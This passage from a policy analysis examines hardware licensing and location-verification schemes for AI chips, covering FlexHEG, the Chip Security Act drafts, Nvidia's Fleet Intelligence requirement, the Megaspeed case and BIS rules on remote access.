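The counter also has to keep its value through a power cut. If it returned to full at every restart, the operator could renew the allowance by switching the chip off and on. If it fell to zero, a power cut would leave a data centre waiting for thousands of new licences. The counter therefore needs memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot rewrite, and the designer has to protect this memory too.

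In this simple scheme, the authority cannot withdraw a licence once the chip has accepted it. The allowance therefore determines how long a stolen chip keeps working and how long an operator has to settle a dispute before its chips slow down. The authority can add conditions at each renewal. It could insist on a timed location check before signing, or ask for the names of the operator's largest tenants.

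### Offline licensing and Intel On Demand

The 1% limit comes from offline licensing, a design that RAND researchers proposed in 2024. They were looking for ways to let companies export chips that US rules would otherwise restrict, so a buyer would have accepted the licence as a condition of getting the chip.

Much of the necessary circuitry already exists. Ansari reports that the RAND team considered adapting the H100's performance counters by adding logic that caps them at values set by a licence. This is probably the cheapest way to build a licence check. But firmware can access the counters, so Ansari would use this method only in the near term and within one country, where cloud providers cooperate.

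Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent for issuing signed permissions to individual processors in customers' hands. Intel sells some server processors with certain built-in accelerators, such as circuits that speed up encryption and compression, switched off. A customer who wants to use them buys a licence, and the processor checks Intel's signature before switching them on.

Intel's licensing scheme shows much less about whether a licence could restrain an unwilling owner. A customer who doesn't pay Intel still has a working processor and loses only the extras, the mildest form of feature loss. The customer would also gain little by breaking the lock, whereas breaking the lock on a smuggled AI cluster could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

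### Thousands of small locks

James Petrie has proposed spreading the licence check across the whole chip. In his design, which Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks each control a piece of circuitry that the chip needs to work. Each block verifies licences itself and keeps its own usage allowance, which falls with every authorised computation. The public key sits in mask ROM, memory whose contents the manufacturer fixes in the chip's physical layout. The random numbers come from ring oscillators, loops of circuitry whose timing varies unpredictably.

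The blocks would take up little of the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them need at most

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors.

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and 400 million is 0.5% of that. Ansari estimates that the blocks take up under 1% of the chip's area. The engineering may be a larger burden, since the designer has to build the blocks into the most performance-critical parts of the chip and show that none of them ever locks out a paying customer by mistake.

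An attacker would have to defeat a large share of the blocks on every chip, which makes physical tampering slow. But no enclosure protects the blocks, so anyone who opens the package can reach them. Having many blocks also doesn't help against a design flaw they all share, or against theft of the authority's signing key, which every block accepts.

That key could also be hard to guard. If every block issues its own random number, a licence for one chip needs 10,000 signatures, and renewing the licences for 100,000 chips needs a billion. Computers can easily produce that many, but the authority could not keep the key in a vault and bring it out only a few times a year.

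### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes putting the check in one place. Its design, called FlexHEG, puts the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, general-purpose processor. This guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read all data and instructions passing in either direction, sign statements about them, and block the AI chip if its own firmware contains a rule requiring this. One enclosure could also hold several AI chips.

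If somebody tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the secrets inside, including the private key the chip uses to sign its statements. The chip can then no longer pass any check. The designer could also have the circuit blow many microscopic fuses, which would destroy the AI chip.

FlexHEG can enforce a licence like the one in the worked example, but it can also be more selective. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring a valid licence only for computations with particular technical properties, such as those above a certain size. A laboratory that runs small models might then never need to apply for one. The security blocks and RAND's capped counters track only how much the chip has computed, so they can't easily make such distinctions.

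The guarantee processor also needs regular firmware updates. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, updates are due every three months, and a chip that misses one stops working. This has the same effect as a three-month licence. An operator that lost access to the designer's updates would also lose the use of its chips, so supply exclusion would extend to hardware it already owns.

### Chips locked to a rule

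A *compliance-locked* chip runs at full performance only while it can confirm that its owner is following a rule, which automates part of the authority's decision whether to renew a licence. FlexHEG would allow many such rules. For example, a chip could stop if it cannot prove that it is near a trusted landmark, or halt a training run once the model scores above a set level on a capability test. Ansari also describes a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a tamper-proof cap on total operations that would halt the chip once reached.

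Such a lock saves the authority work and reduces its discretion, but it gives the operator no chance to explain before the chip stops. Under a reporting scheme, the honest operator in Johor whose poor connection delays a reply to 30 milliseconds would at worst receive a letter or a visit. With a location lock, its chips would stop, as would every other chip that raised a false alarm.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a party may refuse to cooperate with a check, and that inspectors could then presume it has broken the rules, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Inspectors can still change their minds, but a compliance-locked chip responds the same way whether its owner refuses the check, fails it or has no network connection.

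Petrie and colleagues would let the power to set and update a chip's rules rest with anyone from its owner to a quorum of states. They also suggest that chips could require several states' approval before a large new training run. If the United States and China had agreed by treaty to pause such runs, chips that needed both countries' signatures would prevent either from restarting alone.

### What engineers have yet to solve

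Nobody has publicly demonstrated a working prototype of a chip with such a lock. Barnett and colleagues, cited by Ansari, rate on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness" for this reason. Based on the CNAS estimate of development and deployment times, leading firms that started in January 2027 would finish developing the chips between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, and the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

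The wait for deployment matters more for treaties than for export controls. A treaty has to cover the chips a country already has, while an export rule could take effect with the first generation of chips that need a licence to run, because every chip exported from then on would need one. In the meantime, older chips without locks would become more valuable to smugglers.

A firmware update might add a weak licence check to existing chips sooner, but an owner who expected the check could decline the update. The chip would keep running its old firmware unless the owner had a reason to install the new one, such as a tenant who insists on attestation.

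Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, list several unsolved hardware problems. One is how to tell whether a factory has built the chip as designed. A government that doesn't trust the supplier would need to scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the published design, and Baker and colleagues consider this comparison an open research problem. They also call for carefully vetted, open-source circuits for secure start-up and tamper protection, and for the leading chip designers to adopt them. Existing chips that prove insecure might have to be taken out of use.

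FlexHEG avoids some of these difficulties because the guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip. Baker and colleagues think such devices could be fitted to existing chips, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around them. But somebody still has to design and manufacture the tamper-proof enclosures. An H100 in a server can draw 700 watts, so an enclosure has to let out a lot of heat without leaving an opening for a probe.

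All the chip's traffic also has to pass through the guarantee processor, and an H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips. Ansari notes that the published literature has not addressed how much this would slow the chip down. An attacker who defeats the guarantee processor also defeats the whole system.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but accept that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be. Baker and colleagues expect that people will still be able to get around hardware checks until research makes substantial progress. These positions are compatible, because an early lock might well stop a reseller in Singapore but fail against a government laboratory.

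Ansari argues that governance hardware should be judged by whether it reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections, because perfect protection is unattainable. That makes sense for verification, where an inspector can find a broken seal and report it. It is less helpful for a licence, which is meant to restrain a chip that no inspector can reach. A smuggled chip with a broken seal still works unless breaking the seal disables it. FlexHEG's self-destroying fuses could do this, but then an accident with the enclosure could destroy an expensive chip whose owner did nothing wrong.

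### The kill-switch objection

An authority that can stop smuggled chips could use the same system against customers who have broken no rule, and so could an attacker who gained control of it. Nvidia made this objection publicly in August 2025, after Chinese regulators had summoned it over suspected tracking features in the H20. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia described kill switches as "permanent flaws" and a gift to hackers. Today's General Counsel's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusation of Hidden Controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia also warned that tracking and disabling mechanisms would erode global trust in US technology.

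Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling chips without conditions, and it has since released its own monitoring tool. But the objection to disabling chips holds whatever Nvidia's motives, because banks, hospitals and public services increasingly depend on rented AI chips, most of which come from one company.

The harm a stolen key could do depends on what it signs. In the licence cycle described above, a thief with the signing key could issue licences that let smuggled chips run indefinitely, but could not stop any chip. If the authority kept using the key after the theft, the scheme would no longer restrain anyone. If it switched to a new key, chips with the old public key in permanent memory could not accept the new licences, so honest operators would see their chips stop one after another as the existing licences expired.

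An attacker who wants to stop chips could do so more effectively by destroying the authority's key or disabling its signing service for longer than the allowances last. FlexHEG's updates allow a more direct attack, because anyone who can sign an update could distribute a rule that blocks every chip that installs it. But Petrie and colleagues separate the circuit that wipes or destroys a chip after tampering from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

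**Shared approval.** Supporters of hardware licences often reply that no single party should hold the key. If a licence needs signatures from *k* out of *n* governments, a thief must steal *k* keys to forge one. But the chips stop if *n* − *k* + 1 governments refuse to sign, because fewer than *k* remain. With five governments, the numbers are as follows.

| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals that stop the chips |
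|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Each extra signature required makes licences harder to forge and easier to block. If five governments must all sign, the system is very secure against thieves, but any one of them can shut down every chip by refusing. The parties to a treaty that pauses training may want this. A cloud company in a sixth country is worse off than it would be under a single authority, because it depends on all five.

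Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any *enforcement action*. When governments disagree, this rule keeps the chips running, whereas requiring several parties to approve a licence would stop them. Designers could follow the recommendation by building chips that run until they receive a stop order with enough signatures. Such a system would make honest operators much safer, but also smugglers, who could keep the order from reaching their chips.

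A longer licence gives operators more time to appeal and makes a brief attack on the licensing authority less harmful. If licences last 90 days, expire on evenly spread dates, and are renewed only at the last moment, a nine-day outage stops a tenth of all chips. With 360-day licences it stops a fortieth, and if every operator renews two weeks early it stops none. The drawback is that a smuggled chip would keep running for about six months on average, compared with six weeks under 90-day licences.

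That delay seems acceptable for export controls, since a buyer who plans to use chips for several years gains little from six months. It would be too long for a treaty meant to stop a dangerous training run within days. Long licences also protect operators only if nobody can shorten them. FlexHEG's update interval is programmable so that those in charge can shorten it when a situation calls for it, but operators would most want a long interval in a crisis. A long licence also doesn't help an operator after a power cut if losing power erases the allowance.

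When a licence lapses, a chip can be slowed to 1% of its normal performance instead of being shut down. It can then still save a half-trained model, return a tenant's data and request a new licence. This makes a lapse much less destructive, and the operator can still correct a mistake. But it does little to reduce the authority's leverage, because no tenant will pay for a chip that runs a hundred times slower than a competitor's, and the operator loses its customers almost as surely as if the chip were shut down.

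A gentler limit, say 50%, would let a cloud company survive a dispute, but a smuggler could make up for it by buying twice as many chips. Smugglers could still use the chips under any limit that keeps them useful to honest users.

Putting some uses permanently beyond the authority's reach may be more promising. Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" and a maximum cluster size for small-scale users as possible baseline rules. If chips could always run alone or in small groups, but needed a licence to work with thousands of others, a hospital could keep using its diagnostic model during a dispute while a large training run would stop. This would protect tenants better than a general slowdown, but it wouldn't do much for a neocloud whose business is renting out very large clusters.

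Together, these measures protect operators fairly well against thieves and accidents, but much less against a legitimate authority that has decided not to renew a licence. An operator in that position needs a right of appeal, which hardware can't provide.

### Foster's plan for 2027

The Chip Security Act would let the authorities find a diverted chip but not disable it. Its co-sponsor Bill Foster plans stricter legislation in the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article of 12 November. The legislation would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and a chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports the same plan.

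In May 2025, before the current bill, Reuters reported that Foster already wanted rules to track chips and to stop them from starting up without a proper export licence. Reuters quoted two senior members of the House China committee in support, the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi and the Republican John Moolenaar, but both spoke about location, and support for tracking may not extend to a licence check. According to Infobae, Foster said that the Megaspeed affair had increased his colleagues' support, but he linked this to pressure on companies to verify where their chips are.

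The technical case for the new plan is also weaker. Foster says Nvidia's private assurance to him was about tracking and that the company never put it in writing. Neither summary of the article mentions a similar assurance about licences. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That describes hardware licences fairly well, but it was a poor description of location checks that researchers had already demonstrated.

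How easily an operator could avoid the licence would depend on when the chip checks it. A check at start-up would miss a server that runs for months without a restart, and a check on connecting to a network might miss a cluster that its owner keeps offline. A counter that runs down while the chip works would catch both, but it needs the hardware that nobody has yet built. Foster's plan, as reported, also leaves open who would issue the licences and whether chips already in use would need them. If only new chips needed licences, an operator could avoid them for a few years by keeping its old chips.

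## How a duty on chip exporters becomes a condition of supply

The licences that Bill Foster plans to propose would make the chip enforce the rule. The Chip Security Act would instead put a legal duty on chip exporters and leave the chips running at full speed. Exporters can't meet that duty without help from the operators who buy from them, so they would have a strong reason to stop supplying an operator that refuses a check. Nvidia has already begun to set such conditions on supply, although Congress has not passed the act.

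### From locating chips to ruling out diversion

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the House in May 2025. The original bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before they were exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The department would also have had a year to assess additional mechanisms, including ways to verify what a chip was computing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. It would then have had two years to require any it judged appropriate, so the bill could have led to chips with a remote lock without another vote in Congress.

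House drafters soon removed that possibility. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up replacement text from July, strikes out both workload verification and the modification of illicit chips. It also extends the 180 days to a year, lists acceptable mechanisms and adds a clause about kill switches. Most of these changes reappear in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft from late August. The drafting was still rough, and someone had left the question "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" beside the passage on what exporters must help the department record.

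In March 2026 a House committee voted 42 to 0 to approve the version that Rehman quotes, which accepts audits. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) followed three months later. It starts with an assessment of the available mechanisms and bases the requirement on the result. The table compares three of the versions. Its codes are the export classification numbers that BIS uses to define controlled goods.

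| | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report on the assessment due after 210 days |
| Products covered | Chips and computers under 3A090, 4A090 and related codes | Much the same codes, but only products marketed for AI data centres | 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z and similar products, if designed or marketed for data centres |
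| What the mechanism must verify | Location | Location | Whether the chip has illegally gone to a "destination of concern" |
| Accepted mechanisms | Any that verifies location | Audits, certified inventories, timed signals, or others that establish location | Audits, certified inventories, timed signals, or others that show the chip has not been diverted |
| Reporting to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | The same | The department may require a report whenever a mechanism fails to rule out diversion |
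| Later requirements | The department must impose any extra mechanism it finds appropriate | It must require any enhancement it identifies | It may require enhancements |
| Disabling chips | No limit | The act does not direct the department to require a kill switch or geofencing | The same |

The June amendment exempts central processors, network switches and all chips inside the United States. It also gives the department much more discretion than the original bill did. The requirement applies only "to the extent consistent with" the recommendations in the department's own report, so if the report recommended only audits, the rule would probably require only audits. The department could also waive the requirement if it would unduly burden US competitiveness and other conditions were met, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

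For an operator that might refuse, the change in reporting matters more than the extra time. Under both 2025 versions, an exporter had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. An operator that turned off its monitoring would not necessarily have given anyone such information. The June wording would let the department demand a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. That would cover a chip that sends no reply, whatever the reason. The rule would have to allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, which helps an operator with a broken server but not one that refuses on principle.

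Some companies would also have less choice of mechanism than the list suggests. A company headquartered in the United States, or a subsidiary of one, could certify its own inventory if the department was satisfied that it continuously controlled the chips' operation, repair and disposal. Microsoft could presumably do this for a data centre it runs in Malaysia. A Malaysian neocloud could do so only if the department judged it reliable. Otherwise it would have to admit auditors, answer timed signals or find another method the department accepts. The amendment expressly allows requirements to vary by region and by company. Regional variation has a rationale, since the known allegations concern intermediaries in South-East Asia, but the operators with the fewest alternatives would face the most intrusive checks.

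The clause on disabling chips is narrower than some supporters suggest. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes the act as forbidding backdoors. In the June text, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch or *geofencing*, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. This limits what Congress would order, but it doesn't clearly forbid the department from requiring such mechanisms under other powers, and a neighbouring clause preserves the department's existing enforcement authority. The clause on disabling chips also doesn't stop an exporter from refusing to sell to someone.

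### Status of the bill

As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law, and congressional leaders had not released the final text. Eastland reported that the bill needed one last approval to join the final defence package, from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He gave it on 3 December. Two related bills go with it: the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment. Eastland's sources said that the three bills had changed little, but did not say which version of the Chip Security Act they were comparing with the final one. She describes the act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits the June amendment better than the original bill.

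Both chambers still have to pass the package and the president has to sign it. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 219 to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, a procedural vote to open debate on the Senate's version fell short at 50 to 46. But Congress has passed a defence bill in each of the past fifty years, and the chip measures have survived the stage at which the White House usually lobbies for final changes. A year earlier, Nvidia led a successful campaign to remove a different chip bill, the Gain AI Act, from the defence package.

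If the president signed the act in late December and the June deadlines stayed the same, the department would have to report to Congress in July 2027 and propose a rule by September. The requirement would take effect by the end of 2027. The department would also have to assess possible enhancements by the end of 2028 and then once a year until 2031. It could require them up to two years after each assessment, and so as late as the end of 2033.

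### How the duty would reach an operator

If a neocloud in Johor orders 500 servers through a distributor once the June wording is in force, a chip security mechanism must secure every chip in them. Each mechanism on the list depends on the neocloud, because someone has to let an auditor in and the chips have to be able to reply to a landmark over the network. Even a certified inventory requires someone to record which machines have broken down or moved.

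The exporter would therefore want the neocloud to promise its cooperation before shipping anything. It would have to make the distributor get the same promise from its customers, through what lawyers call a flow-down clause. The neocloud would probably have to agree to keep the mechanism running, admit inspectors and give notice before it moved or sold a server. The act doesn't prescribe these terms, but an exporter probably couldn't comply without something like them.

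Suppose the neocloud turns the monitoring off six months later. The 500 servers run as before. The exporter asks for an explanation, waits a reasonable time and, if the final rule requires it, tells BIS that it cannot rule out diversion. The June text does not order the exporter to cancel the neocloud's next delivery. But a breach of the act would count as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act, the main US export-control statute, and carry all its penalties. An exporter would find it difficult to defend further shipments to a customer whose earlier chips it could not verify, so it would cut the customer off to protect itself.

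Exporters also have reasons to be stricter than the law requires. One neocloud's orders are a small part of Nvidia's sales, whereas a smuggling scandal affects the whole company. S&P Global Ratings has warned Nvidia of a possible downgrade, for reasons that include allegations of chip diversion, stricter export controls and the lack of a clear successor to its chief executive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

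The June amendment also gives the department a more direct route. Under the 2025 versions, the department could demand information for its record of chips and their users only from companies with an export licence or similar authorisation. The amendment extends this to anyone involved in the "physical security" or "oversight" of a chip being exported, which could include a data centre operator. A US agency would have trouble forcing a company in Johor to answer, but if the company refused, the agency could restrict what others may ship there.

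Chips already installed abroad seem to fall outside the requirement while they stay where they are. The duty applies when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so an operator that never sells its old servers could keep them without a mechanism. Selling them to another company in the same country might count as an in-country transfer and bring the chips under the rule, which could make a working cluster harder to resell.

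Some operators may also have legal reasons to refuse, because their own countries restrict what data can leave. The department would have to clarify how its rule applies alongside data-localisation or privacy laws, and allow another approach where those laws call for one. An inspection by a local auditor might be enough in such a country.

### Nvidia's requirement of 30 November 2026

On 30 November, ahead of the act, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before House committees in private the next day and before the Senate Banking Committee in public on 3 December.

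It is unclear which companies this covers. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* refers to non-US neocloud providers, which suggests that the company's nationality matters. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* refers to providers outside the United States. A US neocloud with a data centre in Norway might therefore be covered on one reading and exempt on another. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement covers "some" overseas providers specialising in AI. None of the reports describes the requirement as applying to the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon or Google, or to a business that runs its own chips without renting them out.

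BIS would use the tool to check which chips an operator has and where they are. The reports of the announcement don't mention tenants' names or workloads. They also leave unclear whether the operator or Nvidia would present the results to BIS. Business Standard quotes Nvidia as saying that the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", which suggests the operator would, but TechRadar describes Nvidia verifying the chips during BIS inspections. An operator that presents the results itself can decide what to hand over at each audit, but if Nvidia presents them, the operator's main choice is whether to install the software.

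Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still where they are allowed to be. These visits cover servers that are switched off, which the software cannot attest. An operator could therefore run Fleet Intelligence on every active machine and still end up in a dispute with Nvidia over access to servers in storage.

Nvidia has not disclosed the penalty for refusing. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it also has not said when the requirement starts or how it will establish location during an audit, so operators do not yet know what would count as a failure. The company has created a team under a new vice-president for global intelligence and national security, whose tasks include assessing the national security risk of individual customers. That team may well have a say in who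 gets chips, but Nvidia has not described how it will judge customers.

The requirement is consistent with Nvidia's opposition to kill switches, because a supplier that controls deliveries doesn't need a kill switch to pressure a customer that wants more chips.

The announcement may also make the act easier to apply. Under the June amendment, the department must use techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law. Nvidia is making a chip-tracking tool compulsory for some customers, which makes it harder for the industry to defend its earlier argument that tracking might be infeasible, though it remains unclear how accurately the tool locates chips.

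### Megaspeed and the unopened boxes

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is the best-documented case of a company losing its supply after resisting a check. Nvidia put it on its no-sell list in June 2025. GZERO Media attributed that decision to suspected diversion, and Huang gave senators a more specific reason on 3 December 2026.

IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* reports that Huang said Nvidia teams had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found no evidence to support the claims of diversion. Some of the equipment was still in boxes, awaiting installation. When Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, heard that Megaspeed seemed reluctant to have some of these boxes checked, he stopped further deliveries.

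On this account, Nvidia cut off a major customer over an apparent refusal, without having established any wrongdoing. Huang wrote in his testimony that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". Fleet Intelligence could not have settled the matter even if it had existed then, because chips that are still in their boxes cannot sign a challenge.

Huang's account warrants caution. He did not make the decision, and said that he learned of it later and could not remember when. He also has a personal stake in how people see the episode, because he had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Senator Elizabeth Warren rejected his account. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), she accuses him of lying when he said he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips, some of which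 had reportedly turned up in Shanghai. Neither her accusation nor the diversion has been proven.

The order of events is also uncertain. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* summarises a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments that dates the no-sell decision to June 2025. US investigators had opened a case on Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, a month before that decision. Huang said the boxes came before the halt in shipments but gave no date for either. If the request for records came first, Nvidia had another reason to drop Megaspeed, because it knew the authorities were interested. The boxes may have been the deciding reason or only the occasion for dropping it.

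BIS agents and Singaporean officers later did their own check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The company says that it complies with US export controls and that she left in August 2025.

The government acted much later than Nvidia. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that anyone who wants to send them goods under US export controls needs a licence, and that the department will presume it should refuse. One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba and had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian arm. Alibaba called the listing erroneous and promised to seek "all legal avenues", according to *US blacklists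 Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

Nvidia's private decision came 17 months before the public one. Critics of the Commerce Department see the gap as evidence of how slowly it acted. The gap also shows that a supplier can exclude a company long before any authority has published a finding against it. Megaspeed would have had nothing official to contest during that time.

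Experts disagree about how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, pointed out that the department had left out a designation called Footnote 4, which extends a listing to goods made abroad with US technology. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI processors in Taiwan, so McGuire expected the listing to have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already applies US controls to advanced AI chips wherever they are made. Since 19 November, shipments of such chips to Malaysia and Singapore have also needed a licence unless the buyer is a US company or its subsidiary, and the listing means that an application whose outcome was uncertain will now probably be refused.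 Tom's Hardware's argument is stronger for the most advanced chips, but McGuire's point still holds for weaker ones made abroad.

### What a supplier can withhold

Nvidia's leverage over an operator comes from everything the operator still needs from it after the first delivery. The table lists what a chip supplier could withhold and how much evidence there is that Nvidia has done so.

| What the supplier withholds | Effect on the operator | Evidence |
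|---|---|---|
| New chips | The existing chips run, but the cluster cannot grow or move to a newer generation | Documented: Nvidia stopped sales to Megaspeed |
| Partner status | The operator loses priority access to new products | Nvidia has reportedly made Fleet Intelligence a condition of this status |
| Spare parts and repairs | The cluster shrinks as components fail | Inference |
| Firmware updates | Chips run, but keep known faults and may later fail attestation | Inference |
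| Software licences | The operator may lose the right to use or update some software | Inference |
| Technical support | Faults take longer to fix | Inference |

Nvidia can also make its intermediaries follow its decisions. It reportedly told manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Tom's Hardware links the halt to the new US rules. The halt didn't depend on any operator's conduct, so even a neocloud in Johor that had passed every check would have lost its deliveries. But it suggests that an operator on Nvidia's no-sell list would struggle to buy new servers from another official source.

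Chips can still get past such controls. The same article reports that some Blackwell servers were found at a data centre in Shanghai, and that the server maker Gigabyte confirmed it had originally shipped them to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs so that his government can help prevent unauthorised re-exports. If Nvidia agreed, an operator it had dropped might also attract its own government's attention.

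How soon an operator suffers from losing access to new chips depends on its business. A university with a working cluster might not notice for years. A neocloud that has promised its customers the latest chips could be in trouble within months, since Nvidia is already selling Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

At any plausible failure rate, an operator cut off from spare parts would lose computing capacity far more gradually than one whose operating licence expired. If, for example, 5% of its GPUs failed beyond repair each year and it couldn't replace them, a cluster of 10,000 would have about 8,100 left after four years. Failed power supplies or network cards could speed up the loss if one faulty part disabled a whole server.

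Chipmaking tools provide a precedent for using maintenance as leverage. An earlier version of the Match Act would have stopped firms such as ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, from servicing certain machines already in China. Eastland reports that the version now in the defence package allows this servicing with US permission. Congress evidently thinks that withholding service can hurt a customer who already owns the equipment. AI chips need far less maintenance than lithography machines, so withholding service would hurt a cloud operator less.

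Firmware and software are harder to judge. An operator uses Nvidia's drivers under licence, but installed drivers would normally keep working after a dispute. Losing access to updates would first matter when the operator needed a security fix, or when a tenant asked for an attestation check that only current firmware could pass. Huang's account of the Megaspeed case mentions a halt to shipments but doesn't mention software or support.

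Once a company is on the Entity List, the law may stop suppliers from supporting that company's chips, even if they want to. US export controls cover software and technology as well as hardware, so Nvidia would probably need a licence to send Megaspeed restricted firmware or technical help.

Nvidia's published terms barely cover its rights in such a dispute. Its *Export Regulations* page, which lists the export classifications of its products, makes the user responsible for complying with applicable law and disclaims liability for losses from relying on the classifications. The page doesn't give Nvidia a specific right to withhold parts or updates from an operator that refuses monitoring. Any such right would have to come from the contract with that customer or the rules of Nvidia's partner programme. Nvidia hardly needs one for new chips, because a company can usually decline the next order.

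## How cloud providers carry the requirement to the people who rent chips

A tenant that rents chips from a neocloud buys no hardware from Nvidia, so Nvidia can't punish it by refusing its next order, but the neocloud can close the tenant's account.

Since 19 November 2026, operators outside the United States have had a strong reason to use that power. A BIS rule on remote access requires chip suppliers to find out whom their customers' data centres serve, and an operator that can't identify its large tenants may receive no more chips.

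### What an operator can see

A tenant usually rents either a whole server or a virtual machine, which is a share of a server that behaves like a separate computer. In both cases the operator controls the building and the network, and can run an attestation check before it hands the chip over. A tenant with a whole server may control the operating system and could delete a monitoring program. But the operator would notice that the readings had stopped, and it could cut the connection.

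The operator can learn a lot about a tenant without opening its files. It knows the name on the account and where the payments come from. Its scheduling records show how many chips the account holds and for how many hours, its meters show how much power the servers draw, and its network switches count the data going in and out. Encryption hides the contents of that traffic but not the volume. These records are good evidence of how much a tenant uses but weaker evidence of who benefits, because the account may be in the name of a reseller or a shell company.

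An operator can also use power and network readings to guess what the chips are doing. Classifiers trained on records from an MIT supercomputer recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, which shows that this can work when nobody is trying to hide anything. But most of the jobs a classifier flags could still be false alarms. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 jobs in a month, 20 of which are large training runs, and its classifier is right 95% of the time on both training runs and other jobs. It would catch 19 of the training runs but also flag 49 of the 980 other jobs. Only 28% of the flagged jobs would be training runs.

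A tenant could try to disguise a training run by splitting it into smaller jobs, slowing its network traffic or adding pointless computation. Each of these wastes computing power the tenant has paid for, and nobody has yet worked out how much waste it would take to evade a classifier. Even if the workload is undisguised, the operator can't tell from it who will get the finished model. The operator has to ask the tenant, and BIS now expects it to.

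### Which companies the rule covers

BIS announced the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations, the main body of US export rules. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre gives or will give restricted companies access to more than a set amount of computing power.

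A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 embargoed countries, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 and Macau. The Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company is restricted even if all its staff work in Singapore. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS had already taken this view of companies that buy chips (Rosenbaum and Levitt, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026).

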